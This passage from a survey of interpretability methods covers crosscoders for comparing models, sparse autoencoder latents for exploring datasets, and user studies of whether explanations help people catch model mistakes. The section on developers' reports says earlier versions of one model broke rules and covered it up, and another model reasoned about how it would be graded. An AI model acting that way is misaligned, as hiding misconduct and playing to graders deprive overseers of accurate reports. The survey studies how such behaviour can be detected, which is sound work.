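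share in A = a / (a + b)

A latent with lengths 3 and 1 has a share of 0.75. A share near 0.5 means that both models have the concept, and a share near 1 suggests that only A has it.

Training a crosscoder on two models favours latents they share, because these reduce the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average Llama share of only 0.89, so they still helped rebuild Qwen's activations. The researchers therefore reserved some latents for each model by fixing the other model's direction at zero. Steering one of the latents reserved for Qwen turned censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party up or down. Steering one reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. In a comparison of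 two other models, the researchers found a latent that controls whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

In tests on artificial data, reserving latents recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives acceptable in safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. The AuditBench results make that less certain, because false leads kept the agent from finding behaviours it would otherwise have found. The crosscoder study involved no auditor, and plenty of people would think to ask a Chinese model about Chinese politics without a crosscoder. The obvious baseline would be to compare the two models' answers.

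### Latents in developers' reports

Developers already use these methods on new models and describe the results in system cards, the reports published alongside a release. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how Anthropic compared the model's internals at different stages of training to track how it came to recognise tests.

Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside web page summarising the card's methods, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic selected latents by their estimated effect on the output, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Earlier versions of the model had sometimes broken rules and covered it up, and the same site's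 *Overview* reports that latents for concealment and manipulation were active when this happened.

This use differs from Team 1's because someone had already noticed the behaviour, and the latents served as evidence about its cause. The label matters a great deal here. A latent that responds to any text about deception would also be active during a cover-up, whether or not it had influenced the model, so a claim about the cause needs the ablations and matched controls described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers use internal tools mostly on questions where nobody can check the answer, and that most of the examples in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 are hedged for this reason.

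In 2026, developers also began to use natural language autoencoders, which replace the list of latents with a passage of text. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they are now common in audits before release. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, these autoencoders revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its answer, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of labels, but they can include claims that the activations don't support.

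These tools may also be less informative to developers than they seem. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool pointed to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in Russian. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

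## Exploring a dataset through sparse components

An auditor examines latents to learn about the model that computes them, but people can also use latents to study any text the model reads. A researcher with 10,000 chatbot answers or 100,000 political speeches can run them through a language model and use the labelled latents as a record of what each text contains. The researcher uses the model only to compute the latents and ignores its answers.

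Exploring a dataset is an easier job for an SAE, because the labels only have to be true of the texts, whether or not the model uses the latents. It also fits the argument in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) that SAEs are particularly good at discovering unknown concepts. That claim also needs a baseline, because a language model can read the texts and report what it notices.

### From a document to a row of named properties

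Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toolkit on this idea. Their instrument is Llama 3.3 70B with a public SAE of 65,536 latents, about 61,500 of which have labels. They run a document through both and keep each latent's highest activation on any token. The document becomes a row of numbers, nearly all zero, with a named property at the head of each column. Here is an invented example with four answers from two chatbots:

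| Answer | Chatbot | Apologies | Tables | Offers of more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4.1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A user can count the answers that contain tables, keep only those answers, or compare the chatbots and see that only A offers more help. They can also check whether two properties tend to occur together.

The dense embeddings used in semantic search are also rows of numbers, but their columns have no names. Comparing dense embeddings might show that answers 2 and 3 are similar, but not that they are similar because both contain tables, and a user can't exclude the tables from the comparison.

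### Describing how two sets of texts differ

To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each that activate a given latent, then subtract one share from the other. They take up to 200 latents with the largest differences, relabel them using examples from the data, and have a language model condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses. A language-model judge then checks every document for each hypothesised property. In their two baselines, a language model reads the answers to the same prompt side by side and lists the differences, then summarises the lists in one baseline and clusters them in the other.

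The SAE did not clearly outperform GPT-5 alone in tests with known answers. One test compared descriptions of films from a single genre with descriptions of films from other genres. GPT-5 rated how well the SAE's top five latents matched the genre, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same, and the average was 0.75. GPT-5 alone scored 0.90 when given both sets and asked for the main difference. On answers written in different tones, the SAE scored 0.80 and GPT-5 alone scored 0.78. The scoring gave the SAE an advantage, because the judge was told to use the closest match among the SAE's five latents.

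The SAE did better when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. The judge confirmed more of the hypotheses from latents, and these hypotheses described larger differences on average. For example, the latents revealed that Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with a phrase such as "Of course!" 51 percentage points more often than the next model. The closest baseline hypothesis was vaguer, about engaging opening remarks, and had a difference of 13 points. The baselines sometimes found the main difference too. Both the latents and the clustering baseline revealed Grok-4's tendency to invite further interaction, with a difference of about 46 points.

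The SAE also used fewer tokens (in millions):

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model with its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Answers with and without a special system prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The SAE saves the most tokens when comparing many models, because it processes each answer once and can reuse the result in every comparison. However, token counts are only a rough measure of cost. Most of the SAE's tokens in the first and last rows went through the 70-billion-weight Llama, while the baselines mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have a different cost per token.

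### A stronger language-model baseline

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with an improved clustering baseline and a modified version of the SAE method. They also objected to judging hypotheses by differences in frequency, because a hypothesis that rarely applies but is completely reliable can score the same as one that always applies but is little better than a coin toss. For example, if a property separates the two models' answers on only 10 per cent of prompts, but always in the predicted direction, the difference is 10 points. If another property separates them on every prompt, but in the predicted direction only 55 per cent of the time, the difference is 55 − 45, which is also 10 points.

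They propose three criteria instead. The first is generalisation, which they measure on 500 prompts that neither method has seen, using two numbers:

frequency = prompts where the property separates the answers / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it separates them in the predicted direction / prompts where it separates them

Their second criterion is interestingness, meaning whether the difference is new or surprising. Their third is an appropriate level of abstraction. For example, "uses the | character more often" is too narrow to be much use, and "gives better answers" is too broad. Three language models rate interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings.

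The SAE method and the language-model baseline were about equally good on generalisation and interestingness in all three of the paper's experiments, and the baseline gave more abstract descriptions. In one experiment, the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The baseline described the newer version as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing Markdown tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

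Another experiment compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a version trained on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent. Only the baseline detected that the retrained model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Latents naturally miss this kind of difference because they describe a text's content, not its length.

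Neither method found the planted behaviour in the third experiment, where a model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, so no method that uses only the answers could have found it.

These results don't directly contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that the methods performed similarly when comparing only two sets of answers. Their SAE did clearly better only when comparing many models, which Kempf and colleagues did not test. A developer comparing two versions of one model can therefore start with a language model and add latents if small details of wording or format matter.

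### Concepts that occur together

Looking for unexpected correlations is harder for a language model, because it can't keep thousands of documents in view and count. With 61,500 labelled latents, there are about 1.9 billion possible pairs. Jiang and colleagues score each pair by its normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))] / −ln P(both)

A score of 0 means the two latents occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always occur together. If each latent is active in 10 of 1,000 documents and both are active in 8 documents, the score is ln 80 / −ln 0.008, or about 0.91. Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

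They tested this by adding ten artificial texts to 990 from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code and articles. The added texts contained odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis. The high-scoring latent pairs included ones for these combinations. A language model given batches of 1,000 texts, 1 per cent of them artificial, detected the Croatian texts in only one batch out of ten, but detected a combination of baseball and slang in all ten.

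A person still has to read the list of latent pairs, and many of the pairs have dull explanations. For example, latents for questions and answers occurred together with latents for software in the Pile because it includes Stack Exchange discussions.

### "I hope it is correct"

The method's most convincing result is about Tulu-3, a chat model with public training data. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of its training examples and looked for latents in the prompts that correlated with latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX, a notation for formulas, correlated with latents for "hope".

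Algebra and hope have no obvious connection, so the researchers read the examples that activated both. Many of the responses to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct." The researchers then identified five features that these prompts had in common, including having several parts and involving a character.

At this point they had learned something about the data, but Tulu-3 might not have picked up the habit. To find out, they generated new problems and varied the features separately, because features that nearly always occur together in the training data can't be told apart there. Some problems had numbered subquestions, some presented information as a list but asked only one question, and some had a single part and no list. The problems also varied in whether they had a named character, an unnamed one or none.

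Tulu-3 did produce the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a character. It also did so for some programming problems with both features, so the behavior had spread beyond mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained differently from the same base model, never produced the sentence.

The source was a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training responses. It is unclear whether Tulu-3's developers wanted their model to copy the sentence.

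The language-model baseline proposed 100 correlations in the same data and missed this one. A simpler baseline that listed the most common sentences in the responses might have done better. The list would probably have included "I hope it is correct", and a developer could then have looked at the prompts. But the latents linked the sentence to a type of prompt from the start, and they would also work for a pattern with no fixed wording.

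### Grouping and searching by a chosen property

Dense embeddings usually group texts by topic. When Jiang and colleagues used them to cluster 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, they got groups about time, money and counting objects. An embedding that accepts instructions gave much the same groups even when instructed to group by reasoning style. They then kept only the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and clustered again. Solutions in one group used words like "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third stated their calculations directly.

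The new groups were less distinct. A language model that saw only the group descriptions assigned 55 to 75 per cent of solutions to the correct group, compared with 42 to 98 per cent for the dense groups. Choosing latents by label also doesn't guarantee the intended grouping. Jiang and colleagues couldn't find a selection of latents that sorted tweets correctly by sentiment or emotion.

Sparse features also work for search. For the query "model stuck in a repetitive loop", a search using dense embeddings returned texts about repetition. A search using a sparse autoencoder returned a text that repeated "de la peur" over and over, because one of the autoencoder's latents is active on output that is itself repetitive.

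Jiang and colleagues measured search quality on 30 to 50 such queries for each of six collections, and a language model decided which texts matched. A score of 1 means that every matching text ranked above all the others. For the dense method in the table, a language model also wrote example phrases for each query.

| Collection | Dense | SAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
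| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Combining the two methods' rankings gives the best results on five of the six, and neither method is always better than the other. Results for single queries vary much more. The SAE raised the score from 0.235 to 0.810 for prompts that mix languages, but lowered it from 0.719 to 0.110 for prompts that ask for a story.

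### From latents to testable hypotheses

Researchers often want to know which properties of a text predict some outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They train a small SAE, with about a thousand latents, to reconstruct dense embeddings of the texts. They then predict the outcome from the latents using an L1 penalty, like the one that makes a decision layer sparse, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.

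The researchers give GPT-4o some texts that activate a latent strongly and some that activate it weakly, and prompt it to describe a property that distinguishes them. They do this three times and keep the description that best separates other strong and weak examples. This description gives them a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks". To test it, they use a language model, rather than the latent, to mark the property in texts not used in the earlier steps.

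This last test is necessary because a latent can predict the outcome when its description doesn't. Movva and colleagues measure how well a property predicts an outcome between 0 and 1 by its separation, the difference between the average outcome with and without the property. They prove that

separation of the description ≥ separation of the latent − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the property or without the latent)

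Precision is how often the latent is active when the property is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the latent is active. For a latent with a separation of 0.30, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, where both the latent and the property are absent from 90 per cent of texts, δ is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17. The description must then have a separation of at least 0.13. With a recall of 0.60, δ would be 0.44 and the formula would give no guarantee. Most of the effects found in headlines were no larger than 0.16, so even a fairly accurate description needs testing.

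HypotheSAEs generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of these 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant on the new texts. A topic model and two methods that rely more heavily on language models each produced 20 to 24 significant hypotheses. For the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. The two language-model methods cost $11 and $70 and took 10 to 15 hours, although they used far fewer speeches. The topic model cost 19 cents.

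In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, three computational science researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were helpful, 29 were interpretable, and 23 were both. The next-best method, the topic model, had seven that were both, but it had produced only 11 significant hypotheses to rate. The gap therefore reflects the number of hypotheses more than their quality.

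To isolate the effect of sparsity, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* also tests a version that replaces the sparse latents with dense components, such as 20 entries chosen directly from the embedding, and keeps the rest of the method the same. The best dense version produced 30 significant hypotheses, compared with 45 for the sparse latents. Descriptions also matched the sparse latents better, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84, compared with at most 0.64 for dense components. This is some of the clearest evidence for an advantage of sparse over dense components in any practical task, because the comparison changes little else.

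The hypotheses also added information to a list of 300 phrases that earlier researchers had found typical of Republican or Democratic speeches. The list alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses raised this to 0.74. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democratic speeches, and the corresponding hypothesis is that the speakers are criticising the companies.

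Movva and colleagues suggest applying the method to proteins and medical records. Findings in those fields would need a stronger check than a language model's annotations. For example, if a latent suggested that some detail in doctors' notes predicts cancer, clinicians who don't know the diagnoses could mark that detail in another hospital's notes to test whether it predicts cancer there too. A finding about proteins would need a laboratory experiment.

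### Properties of the data and habits of the instrument

A pattern in the latents may come from the reader model or its SAE instead of the texts. The best check is to measure the property again without using either the model or the SAE. Kempf and colleagues did this by counting tables, and a search for "I hope it is correct" would do the same for the Tulu-3 data. If the property has no fixed wording, people can mark it in a sample of texts. A language-model judge is a weaker check because it may make the same mistakes as the reader model.

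Differences in answer length can create misleading differences between models. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 1,000 at random. It will be active at least once in about 7 per cent of 68-token answers and 39 per cent of 496-token answers, the average lengths in the Qwen experiment. A user who counted the answers in which the latent was active would see a large difference between the two models that came only from length. Comparing excerpts of equal length removes the problem.

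A count of zero may only mean that the SAE has no suitable latent. The Croatian test failed when Jiang and colleagues repeated it with a smaller SAE for Gemma 2 2B, probably because no latent had a label mentioning Croatian or Slavic languages. The company that published their main SAE had also removed many latents for harmful content, so that SAE is a poor choice for showing that a dataset contains no such content. Trying a second SAE, ideally for a different model, can reveal some of these gaps.

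Two latents with different labels can also correlate because both respond to the same word. Jiang and colleagues therefore discard pairs that are mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens.

Chance is a serious problem with so many latents. Testing 61,500 latents at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 3,000 apparent differences even if the two datasets did not differ at all. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends testing large sets of hypotheses from SAEs with formal statistical tests designed for them. Movva and colleagues instead narrow the list to 20, test those on new data and require a significance level of 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. A user can also split one dataset in half at random and compare the halves to see how much noise to expect.

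A pattern that passes all these checks is a property of the data, but it may not hold in other data. In the congressional speeches, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a strong sign of a Republican speaker. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and so managed much of the routine business. The phrase may therefore be more a sign of being in the majority than of being a Republican. Speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority would test this.

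## Helping users judge a model's decisions

A user who has to accept or reject a single prediction needs to know whether it is right, and usually can't check by testing more texts, as someone exploring a dataset can. Seeing the model's components might help. If a model calls a skin lesion harmless because it detected no irregular border, a doctor who can see one has a reason to overrule it. In experiments, however, seeing a model's components has more reliably helped people predict its output than notice its mistakes.

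### Satisfaction, trust and accuracy

Researchers measure the benefit to users in three ways that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation or find it useful. Trust, usually measured with a questionnaire, is whether they believe the model is reliable. Accuracy is how often their final decisions are right, and it is the only one of the three that shows whether people decide better.

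The invented figures below show how the three can differ. A model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 of them correctly, and users accept or reject each answer.

| Measure | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Right predictions accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, out of 30 | 10 | 22 |
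| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 74 |

The explanation reduces under-reliance (rejecting right predictions) but increases over-reliance (accepting wrong ones). Users make six more correct decisions when the model is right and twelve fewer when it is wrong. If the model had been right 90 times and users had accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates, the explanation would have raised accuracy by about four points. An explanation that only persuades people to accept predictions, right or wrong, can therefore look helpful when researchers test it with an accurate model.

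Real explanations can have this mixed effect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutoring decisions and found that written reasoning made people less likely to reject the AI's suggestions, whether those were correct or incorrect. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) suggests that people relied too much on an AI that explained itself partly because they trusted it more and felt they understood it better. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that displays the evidence behind a language model's claims. Its 26 participants trusted the model less, but did not rely on it significantly less.

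### Pricing flats with an open model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most careful test of whether a small, visible model helps people. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

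One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weight of each input, and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the two versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the flats. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. This test favours visible components, because "number of bathrooms" is an accurate label and nobody has to interpret a latent.

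The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After practising on ten flats, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new ones, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two flats were unusual, and one of them had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this flat at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom.

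People predicted the model's output best when they could see the weights of the two-input version. They did worst when they could see all eight weights, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them.

People did not follow the model more closely when they could see how it worked. On ordinary flats, their estimates were about as far from the model's prediction with the open two-input version as with the hidden eight-input one, although they said they were slightly more confident in the open version. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people who adjusted its predictions were less accurate on average than the model alone, though still more accurate than people without a model.

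People who saw the weights were worse at catching the large mistake. Their estimates for the three-bathroom flat stayed closer to the inflated prediction. For the other unusual flat, which had one bedroom, two bathrooms and a known sale price, people with a model did worse than people without one, and those who saw the weights did worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

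### Why openness made mistakes harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which people busy with the weights may not notice that a flat has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. People who could see how the two-input model worked could guess its inflated prediction accurately, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see how their model worked guessed that its prediction would be lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout.

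In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all 12 flats before they saw any predictions, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistakes. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the open two-input model and the hidden eight-input one.

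The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people, using only the two-input model. Participants no longer guessed the model's output, which removed that source of anchoring. For the unusual flats, half of the participants saw a red message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the message was shown.

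This fits the overload explanation and shows that anchoring on a guess was not the only cause. But the message also asked people to take the odd layout into account, which might have counteracted other causes, such as a visible formula seeming more authoritative. The experiment did not measure what people paid attention to.

The paper recommends warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until users request them. It also notes that the researchers had designed the unusual flats by reading the weights, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The weights therefore helped the researchers predict a fault but made it harder for users to notice it in a particular flat. The study tested lay people on one simple task, so experts might respond differently.

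### Heatmaps and prototypes

A short list of familiar inputs can't explain an image classifier's decision. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four other kinds of explanation with 950 online workers. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions that support a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph to prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that the model has learned to treat as typical. Prototypes are closer than heatmaps to the components discussed so far, because each is a learned part of the model with a picture attached.

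In one task, workers saw a bird, an explanation and a prediction without the species name, and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet helped them most in telling correct predictions from wrong ones. With it, they believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with three points for ProtoTree. The researchers conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. But the experiment can't show how much the explanations raised trust, because no group judged predictions without them, and people may believe most predictions by default. Such a group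 would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden.

In another task, workers saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. When the model's prediction was right, they succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time with GradCAM, 54.5 with ProtoPNet, 45.6 with BagNet and 33.8 with ProtoTree. The heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, were less useful when the model was wrong and users needed to overrule it, with success falling to 26.4 per cent for GradCAM and 32.0 for BagNet. The researchers did not test the prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on wrong predictions.

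People may also disagree with a model about what looks alike. Workers' ratings of how well ProtoTree's prototypes matched the photographs correlated at only 0.06 with the model's own scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values and separated the prototypes by class, which the models themselves do not do. A more faithful display might have improved the results, but it would also have been more complicated, and pilot participants had already found ProtoTree's full explanations overwhelming.

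Workers still liked having explanations, even though the explanations had given them little help in spotting mistakes. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. They were therefore willing to give up more accuracy to keep explanations when mistakes would matter more.

### Learning how a model will behave

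An explanation might also teach people a rule that they can apply later. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with heatmaps and 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. In the simulation task of Wong and colleagues, by contrast, the explanation stayed in view. The score is

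usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

The best method depended on the task. For a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, GradCAM scored 1.34, raising average accuracy from about 62 to 82 per cent. The best methods scored 1.13 for two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. No heatmap helped significantly for an ImageNet model that often confused two kinds of fox.

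The researchers' explanation is that heatmaps show which part of an image a model relies on, but not what about that part matters. People can guess the rule when a heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, but when it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know which feature of the ears matters. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. This is a correlation across only three tasks, but it suggests that components may have an advantage, since a label such as "pointed ears" names the feature. Pictures alone may not be enough, because in tests of single image components, people could often match similar photographs without knowing what activated the component.

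### Named concepts that users can correct

In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose a list of named concepts, train one part of the model to detect them, and have the rest compute its answer only from the detected concepts. A user can correct a detected concept and see whether the answer changes. The part that computes the answer resembles a sparse decision layer, but its inputs are trained to match concepts named in advance.

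Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested models with six concepts on 705 lay people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Another distinguished two sparrow species, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table shows the accuracy of people's final decisions.

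| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement on emails came from showing people the prediction. Neither group that also saw concepts did significantly better overall than the group that saw only the prediction, on either task. On sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts significantly outperformed people without AI.

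There was some evidence that concepts reduce over-reliance. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the prediction, a barely significant difference. In the sparrow task, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for people who saw only the prediction. The people who changed concepts may have been more careful to begin with, although Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding such participants made no difference in the email task.

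Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly, but people who had changed concepts rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice. They had probably noticed that it sometimes detected concepts wrongly, which is a good reason to trust it less.

In a smaller study by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with a model that was right on seven. They agreed with the model's original prediction 65.6 per cent of the time when they changed concepts and 81.8 per cent when they did not. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether they changed concepts (78.6 per cent) or not (78.0 per cent). All twelve saw concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

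In the same study, 104 lay people played blackjack. Seeing concepts raised their accuracy from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a less accurate one. The combined improvement was only just statistically significant, and letting people change concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further.

### Explanations for doctors

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the clearest improvement among professionals. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. An AI that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave no explanations, or roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images. This gain is modest but potentially valuable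 for melanoma.

Other medical studies often measure users' trust or satisfaction. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found promising results in six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants judged the explanations useful in 75 per cent of cases, a measure of satisfaction. In a study of prostate scans, interactive concepts improved the accuracy of radiologists' scoring, but only seven radiologists took part.

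### Showing latents to users

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a proposed dashboard that would show which internal features are influencing a chatbot's answer, so that users could spot errors. Nobody seems to have tested whether SAE latents help in this way. Searches of arXiv (papers since 2025 on latents, model internals and concept-based explanations) and PubMed (dermatology studies since 2024) found no controlled study that showed latents to people and measured their decisions. The searches did not cover the wider web, so they may have missed relevant studies.

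In the closest user study of latents, a pilot by Kerrigan and colleagues, participants explored a classifier but made no decisions with its help. In medicine, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used a language model to check whether latents correspond to single concepts. That check doesn't show whether a radiologist would make better decisions with the latents.

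Two studies showed ordinary users other kinds of information from inside a language model. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. The researchers randomly chose some of them to see predicted scores for traits such as empathy and sycophancy, calculated from dense activations. The others saw no scores.

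The scores increased participants' trust, but participants did not revise their instructions more often. They had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, so they could have learned from the scores. However, the score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, tracked the intended level only weakly, so the extra trust was not clearly justified.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (*PatchLens*, 2026) gave non-experts a tool for reading and changing a model's intermediate states. They compared it with an interactive guide to how transformers work in a study of 61 people, and the results of a knowledge test were inconclusive. People with the tool were much more likely to try their own prompts (21 of 32, compared with 1 of 29), but the researchers did not ask them to judge whether the model's answers were right.

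Latents would probably be harder to use than the concepts in these experiments. Bogani and colleagues gave people six concepts with names chosen in advance, and for the sparrows they checked by hand that each concept was visible in the photographs. An SAE may have dozens of active latents on every token, and their labels are often only moderately accurate. A dashboard would have to select a few of them, and users could miss a mistake because the relevant latent was not shown.
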